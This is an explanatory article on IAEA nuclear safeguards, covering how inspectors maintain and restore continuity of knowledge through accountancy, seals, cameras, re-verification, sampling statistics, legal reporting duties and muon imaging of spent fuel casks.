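# Loss and restoration of continuity of knowledge in safeguards monitoring

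## How inspectors keep track of material between visits

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, through checks called nuclear safeguards. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful programme. It does so through a safeguards agreement, a treaty with the IAEA that sets out the state's reporting duties and the inspectors' rights.

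Inspectors are seldom on site. They made nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA reported a similar number for 2024, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. That averages just over two per location per year, although plants that hold weapon-usable material get more.

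Between visits, the IAEA depends on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken, trustworthy record that nobody has changed, moved or replaced what inspectors verified earlier. An explainer from Georgia Tech describes it as a chain of verification over time. The chain has to start from a baseline, a verified inventory that inspectors use to judge later changes. If nobody has measured the contents of a drum, a seal on it shows only that they are still inside. The IAEA sometimes seals unmeasured material to "freeze" it until inspectors can get to it, but they still have to measure it.

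### Declarations, counts and books

Material accountancy provides the baseline. The plant's operator divides the site into material balance areas, zones drawn so that the operator can measure whatever crosses their boundaries. For each zone, the operator keeps what the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls a book inventory, which is the last physical stocktake plus all receipts and production since then, minus all shipments and losses. The operator repeats the physical stocktake, typically once a year, and the state sends the figures to the IAEA.

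Inspectors then review the plant's records, count the items, check their identity and measure a random sample. They choose a sample large enough to reach a set detection probability, which is the chance that a check finds a diversion of a given size if one has occurred. Diversion is the removal of declared nuclear material from its declared peaceful use.

The comparison of books with stock comes down to one subtraction:

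MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is calculated as MUF = PB + X − Y − PE, where PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. If a store begins with 400 fuel assemblies, receives 60 and ships 20, its book inventory is 440. If inspectors count 439, one assembly is unaccounted for, and somebody has to explain why. Where material comes in separate, identifiable items, MUF should be exactly zero.

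The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is almost never zero in a plant that handles powder, liquid or gas, because every measurement carries an error and some material stays behind in the pipes. The IAEA expects an enrichment plant to close its balance with a standard deviation of 0.2 per cent, and a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, with one of 1 per cent. Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, puts the capacity of Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant at 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A single annual balance on that flow would have a standard deviation of about 80 kg, ten times the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. Accountancy is the foundation of safeguards, but in a large plant measurement error can hide a diversion.

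A state can also prepare for a count by concealing that material is missing. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, falsifying records, and borrowing material from another plant during the inspection. Borrowing is particularly hard to detect because every item the inspectors measure is genuine. To detect it, they need to know what moved before they arrived and after they left, or to inspect both plants at once.

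### Amounts and deadlines

The IAEA uses two measures to decide how intensively to inspect: the significant quantity and the timeliness goal. The significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in processing and manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. The timeliness goal is the time within which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion, based on how quickly a state could turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

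| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make metal weapon parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds or scrap | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more), unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal; 1–3 weeks from compounds or scrap | One month |
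| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched uranium (under 20 per cent uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium have the shortest deadline because a weapon-maker could use them more or less as they are. Spent fuel also contains plutonium, but someone would have to separate it chemically from intensely radioactive waste. Low enriched uranium would need further enrichment.

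The IAEA bases its conversion times on pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that the state already has the workshops, has rehearsed the process with substitute metals, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the device, and it leaves out the time for transport and final assembly. Even so, the one-month goal is longer than the estimated time for plutonium or uranium already in metal form, which a prepared state could shape in ten days or less.

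The goals in months come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, which also allowed longer goals in states where the agency had concluded that nothing was undeclared. The 2022 edition keeps the conversion times but treats detection time more generally, as a factor in planning how often to carry out safeguards activities in a given state. The one-month figure is still in use. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) recounts a July 2025 letter in which the agency reminded Iran of it. The same document describes timeliness goals as performance targets for the agency's own work. A missed goal therefore weakens the IAEA's assurance that it would have caught a diversion in time, but it is not evidence that a diversion took place.

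### Seals, cameras and sensors

To meet a one-month goal by measurement alone, inspectors would have to remeasure everything in every plutonium store twelve times a year. Seals, structures, cameras and sensors, together called containment and surveillance, spare them most of that work by revealing access or movement while they are away. If inspectors measured and sealed a container in March and find the seal and container intact in April, they can still rely on the March measurement. Checking a seal is much faster than measuring plutonium, exposes inspectors to less radiation and disrupts the plant less. During a stocktake, inspectors can also seal the items they have measured to make sure that nobody presents the same item twice.

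According to Xinhua, the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras.

Inspectors use seals to detect access between visits. The common metal cap seal has a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces, which staff in Vienna compare with a record made before the seal was issued. The COBRA seal holds a fibre-optic cable whose cut strands form a pattern that inspectors can photograph and compare on the spot. Passive seals like these can show that somebody opened a container between two visits, but not on which day. Electronic seals send pulses of light around a fibre loop and log the date, time and duration of each opening. When an operator has a legitimate reason to open something, inspectors can match this log against the declared activity.

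An intact seal alone is weak evidence that nobody has accessed the contents of a container. The 2022 glossary describes a sealing system as the container, the means of attaching the seal, and the seal itself, and requires inspectors to examine all three. An intruder could cut through the back of the container and weld it shut again without touching the seal, lift the lid far enough to remove something if the wire loop is too slack, or break the seal and replace it with a forgery. Examining the container often takes the most work, so the IAEA may seal a spent fuel cask to an immovable object so that nobody has to lift it to check the underside.

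Cameras record movement by taking still pictures at set intervals, from one second to ten minutes or more, and software picks out the frames in which something changed. The right interval depends on how quickly anyone could remove the material. Fournier reports, citing the head of the IAEA's surveillance team, that longer intervals are enough when removal requires a crane. The pictures can show the crane moving an object, but not whether the object contains plutonium.

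Unattended sensors record some of what happens between inspectors' visits. Neutron and gamma detectors record radioactive material passing through a doorway or a fuel channel, and inspectors often compare these data with camera images to see what caused a rise in radiation. Other sensors monitor how the plant is operating. A power monitor on a research reactor measures the temperature and flow of the cooling water, which the IAEA uses to calculate how much heat the reactor produced. An enrichment monitor on the pipes of a centrifuge plant uses gamma, pressure and temperature readings to determine the enrichment of the gas flowing through them.

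Any of these devices can fail without tampering, so the IAEA normally uses two on material that is hard to measure again. These may be two different kinds of seal (COBRA seals are usually paired with metal cap seals) or a seal and a camera. If only one fails, inspectors may still be able to rely on the earlier measurement.

How much the second device adds depends on how independent it is of the first. If each fails one time in a hundred and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in ten thousand. Two cameras on the same power supply fail together much more often because a power failure can stop both. Similarly, two seals on the same lid can't detect a hole in the wall of the container.

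Where the state allows it, many systems also send encrypted records out of the country to Vienna or a regional office, along with "state of health" data on whether the equipment is working. The device keeps its own recording as a backup, so inspectors can fill any gap left by a failed communication line on their next visit. Data already transmitted is safe even if somebody destroys the device. Remote transmission also alerts the IAEA to equipment failures sooner. Without it, the IAEA may learn that a camera failed in January only when an inspector opens the housing in April.

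But local storage has limits too. One detector that travels on spent fuel casks can run and store data on its battery for up to eight weeks. And a recording inside a plant is useful only if inspectors can reach it.

### Present stock, production history and undeclared activity

In a state whose agreement covers all its nuclear material, the IAEA tries to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. These three objectives correspond roughly to three kinds of knowledge inspectors may have, and a break in the record damages some more than others.

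Seals and cameras preserve inspectors' knowledge of the present stock between visits, including the number of fuel assemblies and the quantity and enrichment of the uranium. If the seals or cameras fail, inspectors with access can usually restore this knowledge through re-verification, which means counting, identifying and measuring the items again, because the material is still there to measure. Re-verification may be slow, and for some spent fuel it is very hard.

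Production history is the record of what a facility made, when and how much. For a reactor, operating records give the heat produced over a period and the location of each fuel element, and inspectors can use them to calculate how much plutonium the fuel should contain. Inspectors can check the operator's records against data from power monitors, fuel discharge counters and enrichment monitors. A seal on a storage drum adds almost nothing to this history, and a camera adds only a little, such as the number of cylinders that left a hall. Inspectors cannot go back to take a missed measurement, such as the temperature of the cooling water. They can take cloth swipes of surfaces to collect dust, which can reveal past work with nuclear material but not how much a facility produced each month.

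Monitoring devices such as seals and cameras can expose misuse of a declared plant, such as a reactor running at higher power than its operator reports, but they cannot detect undeclared activity at sites unknown to the IAEA. For the rest of the country, the IAEA relies on environmental samples, satellite images, trade information and, where the state has accepted an additional protocol, wider access for inspectors. From all this it may draw a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. The EU has told the agency's board that 75 states have this conclusion and that evaluation is still under way for another 63. The conclusion is a judgement that the IAEA found no sign of anything hidden, and the agency offers it as credible rather than absolute assurance.

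The three kinds of knowledge depend on one another, as the accounting equation shows. In a store where nothing is produced, the books should give the same figure after a gap as before it, so a full recount can show whether material is missing. At an enrichment plant, inspectors also need to know how much the plant produced during the gap. Suppose they verified 1,000 kg of enriched uranium before their monitors stopped working, and three months later the operator declares that the plant has made another 150 kg. The inspectors weigh the stock and find 1,150 kg, which matches the books. It would also match if the plant had made 200 kg and someone had secretly removed 50 kg. Inspectors can check the declaration against the uranium the plant consumed and the depleted uranium it left behind, which greatly limits how false the declaration could be. But that check assumes that the books include all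 the uranium fed into the plant, so it depends on what inspectors know about undeclared material.

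## What a broken seal or a blank recording proves, and how a stock is checked again

When inspectors find a broken seal or a blank stretch of recording, they do not yet know whether anybody touched the material during the unrecorded period. The finding is an anomaly, an observation that does not fit the declared situation and needs an explanation. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA cautions that an anomaly in containment or surveillance does not necessarily mean that somebody removed material, and that verifying the material itself finally resolves the matter.

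Remeasuring a whole store takes time and money, so inspectors first work out how serious the gap is. They ask what caused it, what somebody could have done while it lasted, whether other evidence covers the period, and what they can still establish by measuring.

### Cause, opportunity and other evidence

A broken seal or blank recording may result from a dead battery, a power cut, a forklift accident, a fire crew forcing a sealed door, or a deliberate attempt to hide something from the IAEA. Inspectors can often tell these causes apart. An electronic seal logs the time of each opening, a camera's status data may show a fault developing before the recording stopped, and a power cut should have stopped everything else on the same circuit. An operator's explanation is also more credible if the operator reports the break promptly and keeps the pieces than if an inspector discovers it weeks later.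 Operators sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency, and the IAEA may agree in advance that an operator can remove a particular seal after giving notice. In such cases, the IAEA expects to be told by the fastest means available, unless it has agreed otherwise.

A gap in the record remains even when its cause was innocent. If firefighters cut a seal, somebody could have reached the material while the door was open. Deliberate interference does not prove diversion, since a government may switch off cameras to put pressure on other governments without moving the material.

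Inspectors can lose continuity of knowledge for a period even when they have complete pictures of it. If somebody has compromised a part on which a device's security depends, the IAEA can no longer authenticate the data, meaning show that they are genuine and come from that device, so it cannot base its conclusions on them.

The gap runs from the last moment when inspectors have good evidence until they have it again. Suppose an inspector checked a metal cap seal on 2 January and finds it broken on 30 March. This seal does not record when somebody opened it, so the gap is 87 days. An electronic seal that logged a single 20-minute opening on 14 February would narrow the gap to those 20 minutes, if the container is sound and the log is authentic.

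Nobody could steal a cylinder during a 20-minute gap if it takes two hours to unbolt and lift, but in an 87-day gap somebody could take it away and put a dummy in its place. If the store held fresh plutonium, 87 days would be several times the IAEA's estimate of the time needed to turn it into weapon parts. At a reactor or an enrichment plant, the operator could also have used the gap to process undeclared material and then remove it, leaving the declared stock unchanged.

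Other evidence, such as a second seal or a radiation detector at the only door large enough for a cylinder, may cover some or all of the gap. The IAEA matches shipments against receipts within and between countries, so a cylinder that the operator says it exported during the gap should appear in the recipient's records. Some fuel plants send daily figures on receipts, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, which makes it hard for the operator to adjust them later to match what the inspectors find.

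Short-lived evidence leads to a detection only if inspectors carry out the right check while the evidence still exists and the check identifies it. Suppose a suspicious batch of uranium stays in the process area of an enrichment plant for ten days, and inspectors come on one random day in every 40. They have a one in four chance of arriving in time. If their instrument identifies such a batch four times in five, the overall chance of detection is one in five.

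Curtis (2009), in *The Problem with Continuity of Knowledge in Enrichment Plant Process Monitoring*, argued that any instrument that flags abnormal material inside a running plant should come with some means of containing or watching the material until inspectors can confirm the finding. Otherwise the plant moves the material on, the cylinders in storage look normal, and it is unclear what the inspectors can do next. The proposed remedies were mostly camera arrays or seals applied by the plant's own staff, and Curtis noted that these might themselves need a backup system.

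A later measurement often cannot replace evidence of what a plant did during a gap in monitoring. Some of that evidence is lost permanently, as it was when North Korea refuelled its Yongbyon reactor in 1994.

### Why a gap means more where failures are rare

A blank recording deserves more suspicion where cameras rarely go blank for ordinary reasons. At one imaginary store, old cameras on a poor power supply fail in one inspection period out of ten. At another, where technicians maintain the equipment well, cameras fail in one period out of a thousand. In this example, somebody at each store diverts material in one period out of a thousand, and blanks the camera in eight out of ten of those cases.

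Bayes' rule gives the probability of a diversion (D) once inspectors have found a gap (G):

P(D | G) = P(G | D) × P(D) / [P(G | D) × P(D) + P(G | no D) × P(no D)]

The sum is easier to follow as a count over 10,000 inspection periods.

| | First store | Second store |
|---|---|---|
| Blank recordings with a diversion | 8 | 8 |
| Blank recordings without a diversion | 999 | 10 |
| Probability of a diversion, given a blank recording | 8 in 1,007, or 0.8 per cent | 8 in 18, or 44 per cent |

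The recordings are equally blank at both stores and the operators are equally honest, so the difference comes entirely from how often ordinary failures occur. Good maintenance therefore reduces the number of gaps and also makes a deliberate blackout harder to hide, because at the first store it would be hidden among a thousand innocent ones.

Other evidence enters the calculation in the same way. Suppose inspectors at the second store find an intact seal on the door, and a diverter could get past that seal unnoticed only one time in twenty. The 8 guilty cases fall to 0.4, the innocent ones stay at 10, and the probability of diversion drops from 44 to 4 per cent.

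The weak point is the starting assumption that somebody diverts material in one period out of a thousand, because nobody has good data for such a figure. If it were one in a hundred thousand, a blank recording at the second store would leave the probability of a diversion below 1 per cent. Two governments that disagree about a state's intentions will therefore draw different conclusions from the same gap, even if they agree that it multiplies the odds of a diversion by 8 at the first store and by 800 at the second. A measurement of the material also shifts the odds, and a good enough one can shift them so far that the starting assumption hardly matters.

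### Measuring the stock again

Re-verification usually can't wait for the next annual stocktake. The IAEA can carry out an interim inspection before then, and one purpose of these inspections is to re-establish an inventory.

Inspectors begin by bringing the book inventory up to date. They then count the items and compare the serial numbers with the operator's list. A count is quick and reveals a missing cylinder, but it would not detect an empty cylinder with the right serial number.

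Weighing a cylinder shows whether it is empty, but not whether somebody has refilled it with depleted uranium. This leftover from enrichment weighs practically the same and is of little use in a weapon.

Inspectors can check what is inside the cylinder without opening it by measuring the gamma rays that come through the wall. Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the spectrum shows which isotopes are present and in what proportions. A fairly simple sodium iodide detector is sometimes good enough to measure uranium enrichment, but plutonium needs a high-purity germanium detector.

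Gamma spectra are better at showing what the material is than how much of it there is, so inspectors often measure quantity by counting neutrons. A nucleus that splits releases several neutrons almost at once, so the instrument counts neutrons that arrive close together to separate them from stray ones. The rate of these coincidences rises with the amount of fissionable material. Plutonium contains isotopes that split by themselves often enough for this to work. For uranium, the instrument carries a neutron source that makes some of the nuclei split. Other substances in the container can distort the reading, and the IAEA gives hydrogen and fluorine as examples. Fluorine is a problem at enrichment plants, which handle uranium as a fluoride.

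Laboratory analysis gives the most precise results. Inspectors weigh the item, take a small representative sample and send the sample to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria, where analysts measure its uranium or plutonium content and isotopic composition. Samples containing plutonium usually have to be shipped under the full transport rules for radioactive material. For uranium, the agency also has a portable method that gives accurate results at the plant.

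Fuel inside a reactor core is harder to reach. One way to verify it is a criticality check, in which the operator starts the reactor and inspectors measure how fast the neutron count rises. If they know the reactor and fuel design, they can calculate whether the core behaves as it should with the declared fuel.

Inspectors then compare all this with the last baseline. For each item, they test whether measurement error could explain the difference between the operator's figure and their own. For the material balance as a whole, the traditional test is whether material unaccounted for (MUF) lies within two or three standard deviations of zero. A limit of three standard deviations gives fewer false alarms than a limit of two, but it lets larger losses go undetected.

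Matching totals do not prove that the material is the same. An operator could replace a stolen batch with uranium of the same weight and enrichment borrowed from another plant. The replacement might still differ in its traces of rarer uranium isotopes and its chemical impurities, which the IAEA analyses in some samples. Inspectors can make this comparison only if they took suitable samples before the gap, so there is good reason to record more than a stock's quantity while the record is still intact.

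### How many items to check

Inspectors divide the stock into groups of similar items and draw a random sample from each. The IAEA calculates the size of the sample with this formula, rounding the result up to a whole number:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of items to check and N is the number in the group. The symbol β is the probability of missing a diversion, set at a level the IAEA accepts, so the detection probability is 1 − β. Finally, d is the smallest number of items a diverter would have to empty to obtain the amount of concern, such as one significant quantity. Inspectors find d by dividing that amount by the content of one item and rounding up. The formula assumes that each check correctly identifies an item as full or empty.

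The IAEA commonly plans for detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, which it calls low, medium and high.

Take a store with 20 equal cylinders of low enriched uranium, each holding 40 kg of uranium-235. A significant quantity is 75 kg. Dividing 75 by 40 gives 1.9, so a diverter would need to empty two cylinders, and d is 2. For 90 per cent detection, β is 0.1:

n = 20 × (1 − 0.1^(1/2)) = 20 × (1 − 0.316) = 13.7

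The inspectors must check 14 of the 20 cylinders. There are 190 ways to choose two cylinders out of 20, and in 15 of them both are among the six left unchecked. The inspectors would therefore catch the diversion in 92 per cent of cases. With 13 checks they would catch it in 89 per cent, just short of the goal.

| Planned detection probability | Result of the formula | Cylinders to check | Actual detection probability |
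|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 2.1 | 3 | 28 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5.9 | 6 | 52 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 13.7 | 14 | 92 per cent |

Inspectors have to check a larger share of a stock than a pollster would of a population, because they are looking for two particular cylinders rather than estimating an average. In a store with 200 of the same cylinders, they would have to check 137, because the diverter would still need to empty only two. Smaller items need far fewer checks. If each of the 200 containers held only 4 kg of uranium-235, the diverter would have to empty 19 of them, and 23 checks would be enough.

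These probabilities hold only if the operator cannot predict which items the inspectors will choose. At the second imaginary store, where the blank recording raised the probability of a diversion to 44 per cent, a clean result at the 90 per cent level would lower it only to about 7 per cent. If that is too high, the inspectors have to check more cylinders or find other evidence.

### Partial removals and good dummies

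A diverter does not have to empty whole cylinders. The IAEA distinguishes gross defects, where all or most of the material in an item is missing, from partial defects, where a fraction of it remains, and bias defects, where only a small fraction is gone. Taking a little from many cylinders gives inspectors more chances to pick an affected one, but each affected cylinder is harder to recognise. For the store with 20 cylinders, the trade-off looks like this if d is the number of cylinders that the diverter has to tamper with to collect 75 kg:

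| Taken from each affected cylinder | Cylinders affected | Checks for 90 per cent detection | What each check must recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kg | 2 | 14 | A cylinder with nothing left |
| 20 kg | 4 | 9 | A cylinder that is half empty |
| 4 kg | 19 | 3 | A cylinder with a tenth missing |

A quick radiation reading that identifies an empty cylinder may miss the loss of a tenth of a cylinder's contents. Inspectors could then take that reading on all 20 cylinders and find nothing wrong. Laboratory samples would reveal the loss, but they are slow and expensive, so inspectors combine two or three methods and take as few precise measurements as they can. Here they might check 14 cylinders, measure nine of these well enough to notice a half-empty one, and take laboratory samples from three of the nine.

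A sample planned to give a 90 per cent chance of catching a diverter can fall short if dummy cylinders are good enough to pass the instrument check. If a dummy passes half the time, the chance of catching the diverter with 14 checks drops from 92 to 58 per cent. Checking all 20 cylinders raises it only to 75 per cent, so no sample is large enough to reach 90 per cent with that instrument.

Even the 75 per cent figure holds only if the instrument's errors are independent from one reading to the next. If a constant flaw in the method lets the dummies pass, they will pass every repeat reading with the same instrument, and the inspectors will need a different kind of measurement.

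An instrument set to reject anything slightly unusual would also reject genuine cylinders. The IAEA generally keeps the probability of a false alarm at around 1 per cent. At 1 per cent per cylinder, a check of all 20 would still have an 18 per cent chance of rejecting at least one genuine cylinder. Each rejection needs follow-up, usually with further measurements, before the IAEA can treat it as evidence of anything.

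### What the state must report and what the IAEA can conclude

The state has its own legal duties while the inspectors investigate. The IAEA bases its agreements with the non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153, reprinted in *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Paragraph 68 requires the state to send a special report "without delay" if an unusual incident leads it to believe that it has lost, or may have lost, more nuclear material than an agreed limit. The state must also send one if the containment changes unexpectedly in a way that makes unauthorised removal possible, so it must report a hole in the wall of a store even if every drum is still inside.

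Paragraph 68 mentions containment but not surveillance, so on a strict reading a camera failure does not require a special report. The IAEA's glossary describes the reporting duty as covering unexpected changes in containment or surveillance, but the glossary has no legal status.

States have to pass the reporting duty on to plant operators. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civilian regulator, does this. Its rule *§ 75.36 Special reports* requires an operator whose plant is under IAEA safeguards to telephone the commission immediately after a loss above the limit in its licence or an unexpected change in containment.

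A special report gives the IAEA grounds for a special inspection, which can be an extra visit or cover places that routine inspections don't. The agency can also seek one when it finds the state's explanations inadequate. It must consult the state first, and it needs the state's consent to visit additional places. If the matter is urgent, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can call on the state to act at once, even if the two sides still disagree about what the safeguards agreement requires.

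The IAEA's reports to the state then mostly cover records and quantities. Usually within 60 days of an inspection, the IAEA lists any discrepancies and says whether it has resolved them. After a stocktake, it reports the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF) and the limits of accuracy. Only an unresolved anomaly raises the question of diversion, which the model agreement provides more than one way to answer.

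If inspectors return to the store of 20 cylinders and find two filled with sand, they have strong evidence of diversion unless the state has a good explanation. They do not have to trace the uranium to a weapons workshop, because the agreement defines their task to include diversion "for purposes unknown". If they check 14 cylinders and all are in order, they can report that they found no indication of diversion, although such a check would miss a two-cylinder diversion about one time in thirteen. If the state keeps them out of the store, they cannot establish whether anything is missing.

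Paragraph 19 covers that last case, allowing the board to report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The board does not have to find that material was diverted, so a record that is broken and beyond repair can be enough to support the finding.

In *IAEA safeguards* (2022), John Carlson, a fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, traces this wording to the committee that negotiated the model agreement. He writes that its members thought it unlikely that the IAEA could ever prove a diversion, and wanted the board to be able to act if suspicion remained after the agency had done what it could.

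Read literally, paragraph 19 could also apply to a state whose camera failed by accident in front of material that nobody can remeasure. The negotiators saw the danger of reports over trivial matters, so they required the board to consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Carlson adds that international fact-finding usually works on the balance of probabilities, so the board cannot conclude that a diversion took place merely because it does not know what the material was for. By that standard, the 44 per cent at the second imaginary store would be too low for a finding of diversion. It is less clear how much suspicion the board needs before it can use paragraph 19. Carlson thinks it must be "sufficient", and he points out that "diversion" and "non-compliance" have no accepted definitions.

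Equipment failure and refusal also differ in law, even if they leave the same gap. Carlson argues that refusing to cooperate is itself a serious breach, so the board can find a state in non-compliance without deciding whether it diverted anything. In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation (Stephanie Liechtenstein, Associated Press, 2026). A state may have good reason to keep inspectors out for a time, for instance after a serious accident, but it must then promptly arrange another way for the IAEA to do its work.

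States that cooperate can explain a great deal. When a state has failed to declare material or activities, the IAEA presumes that this may be part of a diversion, and the state has to show otherwise. South Korea was in this position in 2004, and Egypt between 2005 and 2008. The board regarded their breaches as very serious but did not find either state in non-compliance. Carlson attributed both cases to poor training, regulators without enough independence and a weak safeguards culture.

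## Spent fuel casks, whose contents are hard to measure again

Most of the world's plutonium is in spent reactor fuel, and much of that fuel sits in closed casks that inspectors can't see into. The fuel comes in assemblies, which are bundles of long metal rods filled with uranium oxide. About 1 per cent of the uranium has typically turned into plutonium by the time an operator takes an assembly out of the reactor, according to *Verification of spent nuclear fuel in sealed dry storage casks* (Durham, Poulson and colleagues, 2017). *Antineutrino monitoring of spent nuclear fuel* (Brdar, Huber and Kopp, 2017) puts the contents of a storage cask at 10 to 17 tonnes of uranium. At that rate, one cask holds roughly 100 to 170 kg of plutonium, or 12 to 21 significant quantities, with about one significant quantity in every two assemblies.

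### When a seal fails

Spent fuel first spends several years in a pool, where water cools it and absorbs its radiation. If the cameras over a pool fail, inspectors can check the fuel where it stands. Its gamma rays knock electrons loose in the water, and those that move faster than light does in water give off a blue glow called Cherenkov radiation. Inspectors can look for this glow from above, since a dummy assembly with no radioactive contents would produce none of its own. Inspectors can also take gamma and neutron readings.

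Once the fuel has cooled, the operator moves it into a dry storage cask, a cylinder about 3 metres across and 5 metres high that holds 20 to 30 assemblies behind thick shielding. Inspectors record what goes in and seal the lid. From then on, their knowledge of the contents depends on that record and the seal.

Suppose an inspector finds that a seal on one of these casks has corroded through. Weather is a likely cause, since casks often stand outdoors for decades, and nobody suspects the operator. But if the seal was the only safeguard, the inspector can't confirm that the fuel is inside until the operator takes the cask back to a pool and opens it. If the operator has already dismantled the pool, the cask has to go to another plant.

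Durham and colleagues call this procedure long, costly and disruptive, but put no price on it. They measured a radiation dose rate of about 0.2 millisieverts an hour at the surface of the cask they studied, half from neutrons and half from gamma rays. Somebody standing there would reach 1 millisievert, the usual annual limit for a member of the public, in five hours. Checchia (2018) reported a much lower gamma dose rate, about 0.014 millisieverts an hour, beside a cask at the German power station of Neckarwestheim. Both readings are for closed casks, so they don't include any dose from unbolting the lid and handling the fuel, which reopening a cask requires.

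### Why instruments outside the cask see so little

The shielding that protects people near a cask also blocks the radiation that inspectors want to measure. The cask that Durham and colleagues studied has a steel layer 25 cm thick. Only about one in two million gamma rays from caesium-137, a major source of radiation in old fuel, would cross that much steel without being absorbed or deflected. The outer fuel assemblies also absorb much of the radiation that the inner ones emit.

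Enough radiation escapes a cask to show that something radioactive is inside, but not to show whether an assembly is missing from the middle. A diverter could even compensate for the loss by replacing some lightly used assemblies with heavily used ones, which emit more neutrons. *Verifying Spent Fuel Containers Before Deep Geological Storage with Cosmic Ray Muons* (Poulson, Durham and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which this substitution hid the removal of other assemblies.

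Inspectors could record the pattern of radiation around a cask when it is new and compare it with a later reading. They would have to correct for radioactive decay and for radiation from neighbouring casks, and they could not use the method on a cask that nobody measured when it was new. Brdar and colleagues explain that interpreting a reading without such a record is circular, because calculating how radiation travels out through the cask requires accurate knowledge of its contents.

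### Two safeguards on each cask

Because reopening a cask is so troublesome, inspectors follow the IAEA's usual practice of using two independent measures. *Nu Tools* (Akindele, Bowden and colleagues, 2021), a US study based on interviews with 41 nuclear experts, reports that these are seals and video surveillance.

If the corroded seal was on a cask in view of a working camera, inspectors can review the pictures taken since their last visit. To remove the spent fuel, a diverter would need a crane and a pool or shielded room in which to unload the cask. If the pictures show that the cask stayed in place with its lid on, the original record remains valid, and the inspectors fit a new seal. If the camera fails instead, an intact seal on an undamaged cask also keeps the record valid.

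The number of reopenings that cameras prevent depends on how often camera outages overlap with seal failures. Suppose a store has 100 casks, inspectors check ordinary seals once a year, and one seal in a hundred fails each year. Over 40 years, 40 seals would fail and, without cameras, 40 casks would have to be reopened. If the cameras run without a break in nine years out of ten, their footage would settle about 36 of these cases. In the other four, the camera was off for part of the year, and inspectors can't tell from the seal whether it broke during that time. An electronic seal that records when it breaks could settle some of those.

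When both measures fail over the same period, inspectors can apply new seals immediately. This keeps the gap from growing, but it doesn't establish what is inside the cask. Inspectors must then either have the cask reopened or treat its contents as unverified.

The problem is far bigger if a whole store loses both measures. A diverter would need to open only one cask to get a significant quantity, so by the sampling formula, inspectors would have to check 90 out of 100 casks for a 90 per cent probability of detection. In its 2018 research plan, the IAEA made equipment for verifying fuel in shielded containers a top priority.

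### Imaging with muons

The most developed proposal uses muons, particles that resemble electrons but are about 207 times as heavy. Cosmic rays produce them in the upper atmosphere, and about 10,000 reach each square metre of the ground every minute. Many have enough energy to pass through a loaded cask. Detectors on opposite sides of the cask record each muon's path before and after it crosses.

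Missing fuel changes what the detectors record in two ways. Fuel stops some of the slower muons, so more of them get through where an assembly is absent. It also deflects muons, because the electric charge of each atomic nucleus pushes them slightly off course, and heavy elements such as uranium do this most strongly. The typical deflection, in radians, is approximately:

σ = (13.6 MeV / βcp) × √(L/X₀)

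Here βc is the muon's speed, p its momentum and L the thickness of the material. X₀ is the material's radiation length, which is about 1.8 cm for steel but only 0.6 cm for uranium oxide. A fully loaded cask can be 100 radiation lengths thick. For a muon with βcp of 4,000 MeV, that gives a typical deflection of 13.6/4,000 × 10 = 0.034 radians, or about two degrees. If missing fuel reduces the number of radiation lengths by a fifth, the typical deflection falls by about a tenth. Each muon's deflection is random, so the detectors have to record thousands of muons to reveal such a difference.

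In 2016 Durham and colleagues tried this on a real cask at Idaho National Laboratory. The cask had room for 24 assemblies and held 18, arranged in six columns as seen from the detectors. The researchers compared the scattering in each column with a simulation of a full cask.

| Assemblies if full | Assemblies present | Scattering measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Consistent with an empty cask |
| 4 | 1 | 7 standard deviations below a full cask |
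| 6 | 6 | 1.6 standard deviations below a full cask |
| 6 | 5 | 2.3 standard deviations below a full cask |
| 4 | 4 | Too little data for a firm conclusion |
| 2 | 2 | No usable data, because wind shook a detector |

The loss of three assemblies from one column was unmistakable, but the loss of a single assembly was less clear because a column with nothing missing also measured 1.6 standard deviations low. The researchers estimated that another month of measurement would have halved the uncertainty for the column with one assembly missing. Detecting single missing assemblies matters because a diverter could collect a significant quantity by taking one assembly from each of two places.

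The measurements took about 90 days, roughly as long as the IAEA's timeliness goal for plutonium in spent fuel. At that rate, one set of detectors would need 22 years to check 90 casks. Durham and colleagues expected a purpose-built instrument to be about four times faster, but it would still need more than five years.

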